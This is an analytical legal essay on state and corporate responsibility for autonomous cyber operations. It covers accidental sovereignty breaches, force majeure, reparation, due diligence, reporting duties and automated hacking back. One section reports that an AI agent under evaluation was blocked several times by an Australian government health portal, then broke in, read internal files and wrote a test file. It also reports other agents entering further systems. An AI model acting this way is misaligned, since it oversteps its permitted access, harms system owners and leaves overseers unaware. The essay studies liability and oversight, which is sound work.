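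The British position dates from a 2018 speech by Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, and the government repeated it in 2021 and 2022. Wright accepted sovereignty as a general principle but denied that it creates a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. No other state had publicly taken this position when Schmitt wrote, though he noted some sympathy from the US Defense Department's chief lawyer. Schmitt rejects it, arguing that treaties, court decisions and state practice support such a rule.

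C and A may well disagree about the rule, but a customary rule does not normally depend on the opinion of the state accused of breaking it. A tribunal would have to decide what the rule is, and no international court has yet done so for a cyber operation.

### Does an unintended effect still breach sovereignty?

A would probably argue that it never meant to touch the hospital. Schmitt thinks this makes no difference to whether A violated sovereignty, because the rule does not require intent. He gives the example of a state that uses an autonomous capability only to map a foreign system, which most lawyers consider lawful spying, and accidentally damages it. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated the other state's sovereignty.

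A has a better argument if its mistake was reasonable, for example if its engineers had good evidence that the system could not leave the server in B. In human rights law and the law of armed conflict, an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can excuse a state, and some lawyers would extend this to mistaken self-defence. Schmitt considers it unsettled whether the excuse applies to violations of sovereignty, but he would reject it because the hospital would otherwise bear the loss and C would have no right to reparation. He also argues that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is to make that state carry the risk.

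Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, proposed a slightly milder standard in March 2026. He would hold states responsible for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable when they deployed a system, whatever they intended. He counts both the spread of Stuxnet beyond its target and harm from known ways of manipulating AI models as foreseeable. In his view, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the link between the deployment and the harm.

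The two standards would rarely give different results. Anyone who releases self-directing software into connected networks can foresee that it may go beyond its target, even without knowing which hospital it will reach. Schmitt's rule is simpler for the victim, who would not have to prove what A's engineers could have expected. Both rules give A a reason to test its software. Under Schmitt's, A is responsible whenever the software goes beyond its target, while under Marques's, good tests might support A's claim that an effect was unforeseeable.

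### Can a state intervene by accident?

The ban on intervention is less disputed than the sovereignty rule, and even the United Kingdom accepts it. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a prohibited intervention must bear on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion. Schmitt interprets coercion as taking away the other state's choice, so that it does something it otherwise would not do, or does not do something it otherwise would.

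He illustrates this with a state that locks the computers of another country's only international port. If the state only wants a ransom, it commits no intervention, since it is not trying to change any policy, but it does commit one if it wants to force the country to ship its goods through the attacker's ports. The difference lies in the purpose, since the damage could be identical in both cases.

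Schmitt concludes that the rule implicitly requires intent, and that an unexpected effect can't breach it even if it deprives the other state of a choice. He gives the example of a state that steals vaccine research during a pandemic without wishing to delay the vaccine. When the laboratories discover the theft, they shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. On his reasoning, the theft is not an intervention, and neither is the deletion of C's hospital records, even if A intended its attack on the server in B to coerce B's government.

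This conclusion depends on the definition of coercion. Schmitt quotes a 2019 Dutch government letter under which the goal must be to change the target state's behaviour, and a goal requires intent. He also cites an Australian definition that refers to means which effectively deprive a state of its ability to control or decide sovereign matters. This wording places more emphasis on the result, and a lawyer for C could use it to argue that losing control is enough. Schmitt's account also leaves unclear how to treat a state that releases software for another reason, knowing it will probably cripple foreign hospitals. Such a state is reckless, but it isn't trying to change anyone's policy.

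On the British view, sovereignty is not a separate rule. If intervention also has to be deliberate, an accidental intrusion that falls short of force breaches no rule on sovereignty or intervention. C could complain only if another obligation applied, for example under a treaty. The same would be true if another state's stray software hit a British hospital.

### Accidental uses of force

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Marques writes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge whether a cyber operation amounts to force mainly by its consequences, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Haataja, lawyers generally consider Stuxnet a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges. Judged by its consequences, deleting appointment records would probably not be force, but switching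 off the hospital's ventilators could be.

Marques argues that the consequences matter, not the intention. He relies on the phrase "scale and effects" in the *Nicaragua* judgment, but the court used it to separate armed attacks from lesser incidents, not to dismiss intention. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the same court noted that nobody had shown that Iran laid a particular mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. Judges may therefore still consider what a state intended.

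A comparable accident with a conventional weapon happened in March 2022, when an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret. Pakistan protested at the violation of its airspace, and neither government treated the event as an armed attack. One crash that killed no one is weak evidence, but it suggests that states may treat a stray weapon as a violation of territory. In C's case, the answer would again depend on the disputed sovereignty rule.

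### How long the breach lasts

Under Article 14, an act completed in a moment breaches an obligation at that moment, even if its effects last. A continuing act breaches the obligation for as long as it goes on. The Commission's commentary gives examples of continuing acts, such as unlawfully detaining a foreign official and stationing troops in another country without its consent.

If any unauthorised access is a breach, A's system resembles the troops because it was in the hospital's network without C's consent. The breach would then have lasted 58 minutes, from 02:00 to 02:58, and a faster halt would have shortened it. The analogy is natural, but no international court has ruled on it.

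If only serious effects count, the breach consists of deleting the records at 02:20. It does not continue through the weeks the hospital may struggle without them, and halting the system at 02:21 would not have shortened it. The answer might change if the system had encrypted the records and A had kept the key. A would then be withholding something it could return, which is closer to detaining a person than to destroying an object.

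### Could A plead that it had no time?

A's most sympathetic defence is that nobody could have stopped the system in 14 minutes. The nearest legal argument is force majeure, which Article 23 recognises when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A typical case is a storm driving a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

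The threshold for force majeure is high. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand. France later agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but let them leave early, and it pleaded force majeure for one of them. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal ruled that the plea requires absolute and material impossibility, and that greater difficulty is not enough. A plea based on lack of time would fail for a similar reason if a better alarm, or authority for the duty officer to stop the system, would have solved the problem.

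Even if A truly could not comply between 02:06 and 02:20, that would not help it much, because it could have complied earlier by not releasing the system or by restricting it. Article 23 excludes force majeure if the situation is due, alone or in combination with other factors, to the conduct of the state pleading force majeure. According to the commentary, the plea does not cover situations caused by a state's own neglect, even if the injury was accidental.

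The exclusion has limits. The commentary still allows the plea where a state contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith, and its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. Suppose A's system was safe in every test, but a third party then seized it by a previously unknown method and sent it into the hospital. A would have contributed by releasing the system but might still have a defence. This is close to the one exception in Marques's standard.

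Article 23 also bars the plea for a state that has assumed the risk of the situation. The commentary requires the state to have accepted the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation, so releasing unpredictable software is not enough by itself. A would meet this requirement if it had promised C to answer for any stray effects. Without such a promise, A's own contribution to the situation is the stronger ground for rejecting its plea. If the plea did succeed, Article 27 would still leave open whether A should compensate C for its material loss.

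### Ending the breach and repairing the damage

Under Article 30, a responsible state must stop a wrongful act that is continuing and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it won't happen again. The duty to stop applies only while the breach continues and the rule breached is still in force. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, the tribunal found a continuing breach but refused to order France to return the agents because its three-year obligation had expired.

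If A's presence in the hospital's network was a breach in itself, A had to end it, and did so at 02:58. But if a dormant copy of the software remained there, the breach would arguably continue. Going back in to delete the copy would be another unauthorised access, so A would have to ask C's permission or tell the hospital how to remove the software. Either step would reveal a secret operation, but the embarrassment would not remove A's obligation. A promise not to repeat the incident might include stricter checks on targets, or a rule that the duty officer may halt the system without asking anyone.

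Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury that the wrongful act caused. Boutin notes that the legal consequences of a wrongful act arise without a claim, so A owes reparation even before C knows whom to blame. If A still has a copy of the records, it should return them. It should also compensate the hospital for losses that can be measured in money, such as the cost of extra staff. A may owe an acknowledgement or apology for any remaining injury.

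Late intervention can make this bill much larger. In the original case it didn't, because the system deleted everything at 02:20. Suppose instead that it had begun deleting 1,000 records a minute at that time and continued until the halt:

| Time of halt | Attributable to A? | Time in C's network without consent | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | Yes | 15 minutes | None |
| 02:30 | Yes | 30 minutes | 10,000 |
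| 02:58 | Yes | 58 minutes | 38,000 |

The second column is the same in every row because the system belonged to A's unit from the moment of release. Halting the system at 02:15 would have prevented any loss of records, but on the African Union's view A would still have breached C's sovereignty. Between 02:30 and 02:58 the hospital would have lost another 28,000 records, and A would owe reparation for those too.

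Under Article 39, reparation also depends on whether the victim, here the hospital, wilfully or negligently contributed to the harm. If the hospital had a good backup and didn't use it for a week, A would probably not have to pay for the whole week. C could reply that hospital staff facing an unexplained intrusion needed time to check that the backup was safe.

### When the speed of the response affects the breach itself

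Some rules require a state to take reasonable care instead of forbidding a result. They include the duty in war to take feasible precautions, some human rights obligations, and due diligence, whose scope in cyberspace is disputed. Under such a rule, the 52 minutes could affect whether A committed a breach at all. C would want to know how long the alert went unread, who had authority to halt the system, and whether the unit had ever practised halting it.

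A quick response would help A under such a rule, and an unavoidable delay might excuse it. If the unit reacted at once but the system needed 20 minutes to obey any stop command, the officers on duty could not have saved the records, so C could not fairly blame them for the loss. C could still blame the commanders who approved the release if they knew about the delay and had not limited what the system could do in the meantime.

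## Who answers when a private company's system breaks into another country's computers?

A cyber operation is easy to attribute to a state when a military unit releases the software, but no state released the agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI, an American company, was running it while evaluating an unreleased model. Australia therefore had to ask whether the United States owed it anything, and whether Australian law could apply to a company based in San Francisco.

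### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and publishes Medicare figures through an online portal used mostly by researchers. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, the agent tried to get non-public data from another Australian health body, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal. It got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in California). The portal had blocked it several times before that, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

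The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said nobody's personal details were involved. His government has not published the findings of its own review, so outsiders can't use them to check OpenAI's account. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

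The news took 97 days to reach the public. The dates below are in Australian time:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI learned of the intrusion | 19 June to about 11 August | About 53 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia | About 11 August to 10 September | About 30 days |
| The news reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| Albanese told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

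OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. It found the intrusion only because it reviewed the records of billions of past runs, which it did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might not have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The government was also slow. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff first looked at it 35 and a half hours later.

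By August it was too late to prevent the access, but the delay left the weakness in the portal open to anyone else who found it. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, about five weeks after OpenAI learned of the intrusion. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it has fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary partly compiled by software. Even if ten hours is much too low, five weeks was a long time to leave a government server exposed.

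### What Australia and OpenAI did next

Albanese called the incident unacceptable but said its effect on privacy was minor. On 6 October Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. He said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", and had learned that it is better to warn people even with partial information. That is a weak excuse, because a one-line warning in August would have let Services Australia take the portal offline while OpenAI kept investigating. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

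The inquiry, a committee with members from both main parties, sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see those models early.

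Albanese had meanwhile set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by his department and several security and AI agencies. On 10 November he published its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. He also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties.

Press reports differed on what this changed. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the review recommended only that officials consider such a rule, with no start date. Both are right, because Albanese promised more than the review had asked for. In early December the promise still depended on a bill that the government expects to introduce in 2027, and OpenAI had faced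 no legal penalty in Australia.

### Why the intrusion was not an act of the United States

A state does not answer for a company merely because the company is registered, taxed or regulated there. If it did, every government would be liable for every crime its citizens committed abroad. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a company's conduct becomes the state's own in a few situations, mainly these:

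- The state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, under the disputed test of Article 8. An example would be an American intelligence agency hiring OpenAI to collect Australian health data.
- The state's law had given the company governmental powers, and the company was using them, under Article 5. An example would be a law that let a private firm disable criminals' servers on behalf of the police.
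- The state later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own, under Article 11.

To adopt a private act as its own, a state must do more than approve of it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as an act of Iran. It did treat the continued occupation as one after Ayatollah Khomeini announced on 17 November that it would go on until Iran got what it wanted. Similarly, a US president who praised OpenAI's technology the day after the Medicare disclosure would not have adopted the intrusion, but one who announced that the United States would keep the files and send the agent back might have.

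Nothing published points to any of these situations. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, writes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion, but that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act if the agent had come from a Russian or Chinese company. That assumption would be dangerous, and it would be legally mistaken because the rules of attribution are the same for an adversary's companies as for an ally's.

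The Tehran case also shows that a state can be responsible even when a private group's act is not attributed to it. The militants' seizure of the embassy was not Iran's act, but the court held Iran responsible for the first days too, because Iran itself had failed to protect the embassy as treaties required.

### What due diligence requires

Due diligence is the idea that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*. More than forty sailors died when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it ruled against Albania under this obligation.

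The judges refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled its waters. But they accepted circumstantial evidence, because a victim can rarely collect evidence on another state's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines.

The court then asked whether Albania had had time to act. A lookout reported the ships at about 13:00, and the first explosion came almost two hours later. The judges thought that was enough time to warn the ships, and Albania had not tried. An intervention is late when it needs more time than is available, and a warning takes only minutes.

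The Tallinn Manual's experts adapted the duty to cyber operations. Under Rule 6, a state must not allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such an operation. The experts held that the duty applies only if the state knew of the operation or should have known of it in the normal course of events. An operation by a private party can trigger the duty, because the state answers for its own failure to act.

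Australia would struggle to prove nearly every element. The agent read some files and wrote a small one. These acts affect Australia's rights only on the view that any unauthorised access breaches sovereignty. By Albanese's description, the consequences were not serious.

The claim fails most clearly on the question of what the state knew. OpenAI's staff learned of the intrusion only in August, and their knowledge does not count as the state's because they are not American officials. The US government knew by 24 September at the latest, because Albanese had announced the intrusion by then. Even if OpenAI had told an American agency on the day it found out, the intrusion would already have been over for 53 days, leaving nothing to stop.

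American officials had reason to know of the general danger from 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that was a month after the Medicare intrusion. If another American company's agent enters a foreign system in 2027, the victim will have a better argument that the United States should have known, though the Tallinn experts had in mind knowledge of particular operations, not of a general risk.

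A test based on what a state knew also gives governments a reason not to require companies to report intrusions, because a government that receives reports may have to act on them, while one that doesn't can say it did not know. Extending the test to what the state should have known reduces the problem. But if no agency receives such reports, it is hard to say what the state would normally have learned.

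### Does the duty bind in cyberspace, and does it include prevention?

States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence is law in cyberspace. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Japan and the African Union have said that it is. The United States told a UN group of experts in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to show a general obligation of this kind. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts.

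The doubters point out that the voluntary norms governments agreed at the UN in 2015 say only that states "should" not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. They argue that governments would not have written "should" if the duty already existed. Supporters answer that *Corfu Channel* applies to territory in general, that nobody has shown an exception for computers, and that voluntary norms can't cancel binding rules. The supporters have the stronger argument on the principle, but the principle is of little use to victims while leading cyber powers reject it.

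Australia's published position does not help it much either. Australia says a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. A private company's intrusion is not normally an internationally wrongful act, since no state committed it, so the statement, read literally, doesn't cover the Medicare case.

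The harder part of the dispute is whether states must prevent harmful operations. The Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent them or to monitor networks for them, partly because monitoring would be costly and would intrude on people's privacy. Environmental law requires more of states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence includes adopting appropriate rules and enforcing them with some vigilance against both public and private operators.

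The closest precedent for a company causing harm across a border is also environmental. Fumes from a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and limited the smelter's operations. But Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for proven damage, and the tribunal's principle of state responsibility covers only injury of serious consequence.

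If states accepted a similar duty for AI agents, Australia would not need to show that the US government knew about a particular agent. It could ask what rules American companies had to follow before connecting an unreleased model to the internet, and who checked that they did. That question is more useful when an operation ends before anyone notices it. But states are unlikely to accept the duty soon, because each would have to supervise its own industry to a standard that other states could challenge.

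### Offences that require intent

As for the company itself, most computer misuse laws punish people who break in on purpose. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Australia and the United States have joined, requires states to criminalise intentional access to computer systems without right. Under the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, a prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

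In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences because an agent is not a legal person and can't have intent in law. The prosecutor has to find the intent in the people or company that deployed the agent, which is very difficult when they neither directed nor foresaw what it did.

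Australian law offers two ways round this, and neither works well here. First, a court can find a company's intent in a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. But an employee, officer or agent must still have committed the physical act, and Parliament wrote that rule with human agents in mind. Second, a person intends a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An employee who starts a single run has no such awareness. If a billion runs produced 100 intrusions, the chance for each run would be one in ten million. The company as a whole could expect about 100 intrusions, but it would not know where or when, and in June OpenAI had not yet counted the actual intrusions.

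HeadTopics reports that Australia's federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Its claim that the agent broke no current law is too strong, because no court has considered the question and the government was still examining it in October.

The review therefore proposed a different kind of offence, one that would not require intent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations, it would apply if a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that develops it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Burke argued for the change on the grounds that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

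Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company avoids conviction if it proves that it had adequate procedures. The wording of the AI proposal seems to require the prosecutor to prove that the company's steps were inadequate. This difference could decide many cases, because the company holds the evidence about monitoring and internal warnings. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws.

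### Negligence and strict liability

A victim can also sue for compensation. In negligence it must show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison, and a company is careless if it skips a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the 100 intrusions in the illustration each cost the victim $50,000, or $5 million in all, and monitoring that would have prevented them costs $1 million. The company should have bought the monitoring. The answer is the same for a single run, where the monitoring costs a tenth of a cent and the expected harm is half a cent. Negligence can therefore deal with rare accidents in huge numbers of runs, which intent can't.

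The intrusion may have been foreseeable in June 2026. Dana McKay of RMIT University thinks it is disingenuous to call the models "misaligned", since they are programmed to overcome obstacles. OpenAI had known since late May that some of its agents had reached the internet without permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues that the company could simply have disconnected the machine, but that doesn't suit an agent whose task was to look things up online. Pausing any agent that kept trying after a website had refused it would have been more practical.

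A victim would find all this hard to prove from outside the company. Strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, would remove that burden. Its supporters argue that the developer can prevent the harm and insure against it more easily than a stranger can. They also argue that courts deciding negligence cases examine how carefully a company ran its tests but seldom ask whether it should have run a billion of them. Strict liability would give the company a reason to run fewer tests, because it would pay for the harm from every intrusion.

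One objection is that some of those tests exist to find dangerous behaviour before release, so making them expensive could leave the public worse off. A stronger objection is that companies would have good reason to search less if they owed money for every incident they discovered, and victims like Services Australia might never find out. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents as a result.

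Strict liability for the victim's actual costs would probably survive that objection if the penalty for hiding an intrusion were many times larger than those costs. Services Australia's costs were mostly staff time, a small sum for OpenAI. Walsh doubts that fines alone can work on companies this rich and wants their executives to be criminally liable. Australia's judges are unlikely to introduce strict liability. In 1994 the High Court absorbed the old English rule of strict liability for dangerous things escaping from land into ordinary negligence, though it accepted that more dangerous activities demand more care.

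### Reporting duties

No compensation rule helps a victim who doesn't know about the intrusion, so reporting duties may matter more than liability. The main existing ones did not fit this case:

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian critical infrastructure law | The operator of the affected system | A cyber incident with an impact on the system | 12 or 72 hours, depending on severity |
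| Australian privacy law | The organisation that held the data | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess |
| California's frontier AI law | The AI developer | Mainly death or injury, or signs of increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
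| Proposed Australian duty | AI companies | Misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents | Not yet set |

The two Australian laws in force require the organisation that suffered the incident to report it, which doesn't help if that organisation hasn't noticed. The Californian and European laws put the duty on the developer, but whether it must report depends on how serious the harm was, and the report goes to officials in California or Brussels. None of the four laws clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

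Under the Australian proposal, the duty to report would depend on what the agent did, regardless of the harm. That would have covered the Medicare intrusion, but it could also produce many trivial reports, since agents often try things they shouldn't. A workable threshold might be any entry into someone else's system without permission, however little the agent took. The review also recommends that the government consider near misses and protect companies that report promptly. It suggests copying Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use what an organisation tells them about a cyber incident. Those rules give no immunity, so a company could still face a case built on other evidence.

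A 72-hour deadline starting on 11 August would have brought the warning forward by 27 days, and a 15-day deadline by 15 days. Neither would have shortened the 53 days before OpenAI knew. The deadline should run from reasonable suspicion, because if it ran from the company's confirmation of the facts, OpenAI's reason for waiting would remain a good excuse. The law also has to specify whom to notify, or the next report may go to the same public inbox.

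### Suing and prosecuting across borders

If Australia had a suitable offence and enough evidence, its courts could hear the case, because the access happened on a computer in Australia and a company can't claim the immunity that protects foreign states. Bringing the accused to Australia would be harder. Extradition applies to people, not companies, and generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The American computer misuse statute requires intent, so Australia might not be able to extradite an executive charged only with failing to prevent an intrusion.

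American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines. California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines but allows courts to enforce ordinary awards of compensation. An Australian court's award for the cost of cleaning up the portal might therefore be easier to collect in San Francisco than a much larger fine.

Australia's strongest leverage is commercial, because OpenAI wants to do business there and the government can set conditions for selling or training models in the country, as the inquiry proposed. A smaller state whose market no AI company needs has much less leverage.

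Authorities in the company's home country don't have these problems. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. Two days later Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over suspected intrusions into banks by AI agents, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. But state attorneys general act for their own residents, so California could win its case without Services Australia receiving any money.

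## May an automated system strike back at another state without a human decision?

A state under attack may prefer to disable the attacking server, even one in another country, because a lawsuit against the intruder can take years. Security specialists call this hacking back. No general rule of international law requires a person to approve each such act. But breaking into a foreign server may be unlawful unless the state has a recognised justification, and most justifications depend on facts that software can rarely establish in a few seconds.

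### The case for letting software respond

In a hypothetical case, a program on a rented server in state E starts switching off 60 electricity substations in state D at 03:00, one every five seconds, so all of them will be off within five minutes. D's duty officer would need 15 minutes to confirm the attack and get permission to act. D's defence software could disable the server in ten seconds, when only two or three substations would be off.

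In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), the American law professor Peter Margulies argues that overly strict limits on a victim's response favor whoever strikes first. During an all-out attack on a power grid, the victim may not have time to check whether its firewalls have held. He thinks some attacks leave more time. If officials find malicious emails addressed to power-plant staff, for example, they can search the plant's network and warn employees before doing anything abroad.

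D can also respond without acting on a foreign server. Its software can block the server's traffic or disconnect the substations from the internet, and D needs no special justification to defend its own network. D could even block all traffic from E, an unfriendly but lawful act that lawyers call retorsion. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, legal researcher Marta Stroppa concludes that retorsion is the only kind of response states could cautiously leave to software.

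Hacking back becomes attractive when blocking would fail, for example because the server controls thousands of infected machines that D can't block one by one. D then has three main justifications to consider:

| Justification | When D may use it | Must D know which state is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | A state has breached an obligation it owes to D | Yes |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent danger threatens one of D's essential interests | No |
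| Self-defence | An armed attack is under way or, on a disputed view, imminent | Yes on the traditional view, though some states accept self-defence against private groups |

### The conditions for a countermeasure

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state stop or repair its breach. D can take one only after a breach that is attributable to the state it targets. The server's address gives its location but doesn't show who controls it. If a criminal gang rented the server, E has done nothing wrong merely by hosting it, and D can't take countermeasures against a gang. D could argue that E knowingly let the gang carry on, but states disagree about whether that would breach a binding duty.

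Article 52 of the Articles on State Responsibility also requires D to call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, and to give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. D may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. On Stroppa's narrow reading of this exception, D must still make the demand, although some scholars doubt that customary law requires one.

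Software could send a demand automatically, but a demand that arrives one second before the strike leaves no time to comply. The exception for urgency depends on the circumstances of each case, so the software would also have to identify which attacks are really urgent rather than apply the exception to all of them.

The countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. It must aim to make the responsible state comply, not to punish it, and D must stop once that state complies. As far as possible, D should choose a reversible measure, so cutting the server off for an hour is safer than wiping it. D may not use force. Software can easily count the substations D has lost, but it also needs information about what else the server does to judge whether D's response is excessive.

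A countermeasure against E does not excuse a breach of D's obligations to anyone else. Suppose the server also processes payments for a public agency in state F. If disabling it breaches an obligation that D owes to F, D is responsible to F even if its action against E was lawful. Inconvenience to F alone does not make D responsible.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong attribution?

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures acts on its own assessment and at its own risk, and may be responsible if that assessment is wrong. If D disables a server belonging to E's government and later learns that state G ran the attack, D has wronged E, because D's honest belief that E was responsible does not make the act a lawful countermeasure.

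Automation increases this risk because it leads to more decisions. Suppose D's software identifies the responsible state correctly 95 per cent of the time, which would be impressive for a judgement made in seconds. If it strikes back 200 times a year, about ten of those strikes will hit the wrong state. A minister who approved three strikes a year with the same accuracy would approve a strike on the wrong state about once every seven years.

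Stroppa doubts that software can make these judgements, because a programmer can't encode how to weigh the gravity of an injury or the reliability of intelligence. That objection is weaker against language models, which can read an intelligence report and compare it with other evidence. But a better model can't use evidence that nobody has collected. In July 2026 Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it before it knew whose model was responsible, even though its investigators had far longer than ten seconds.

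### Necessity, which needs no attribution

Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity if breaching an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The plea is available whether a government, a gang or nobody in particular caused the peril, so in the invented case D could disable the server without knowing who controlled it. This makes necessity the most promising justification for a fast response.

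The limits of the plea are strict, however:

- Disabling the server must be the only way. If D could have saved the substations by disconnecting them from the internet, the plea fails, even if that would have been more expensive.
- D must be able to establish the peril objectively. A mere possibility of harm is not enough.
- D may not seriously impair an essential interest of E. If the server also handled E's emergency calls, D would probably have to leave it running.
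- D must not have contributed to the situation. E would point to any serious flaw that D had known about for months and left unrepaired.

A program could check the first condition if engineers had listed the alternatives in advance. The third would be hard to check, because owners of foreign servers do not publish what runs on them. France has also said that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case, which seems to rule out leaving it to software. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether necessity can ever justify force, while France says that it can't. According to Stroppa, only a few states, including France and Japan, had accepted the plea in their published positions on cyberspace.

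### Mistaken self-defence

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, meaning the gravest forms of force, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly called a cyber operation an armed attack. But a state could connect weapons to software that determines when an attack has begun, and the software could be wrong.

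Lawyers disagree about who should bear the consequences when a state responds to an attack that did not happen. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On one reading, this imposes strict liability, so the state has broken the law however careful it was. On the other, the state has not broken the law if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable given the information it had at the time. The Tallinn Manual's experts took the second view.

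The most cited precedent dates from 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be responsible for such a factual mistake, and several other states seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted this excuse, but only for on-the-spot defensive reactions, when there is no time to deliberate. Whether this covers software is debatable, because the state had time to deliberate before it switched the software on.

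Legal writing on AI and the use of force offers three scenarios that test the alternatives. In each, states deploy uncrewed armed submarines that decide for themselves when to fire. The last column assumes a stricter standard, "abundance of caution", that the same writing proposes:

| What happens | Strict liability | Objective reasonableness | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's submarines mistake two of B's passing warships for attackers and sink them | A is responsible | A may not be, if its testing and its mistake were reasonable | A probably is, because thorough tests should have exposed the fault |
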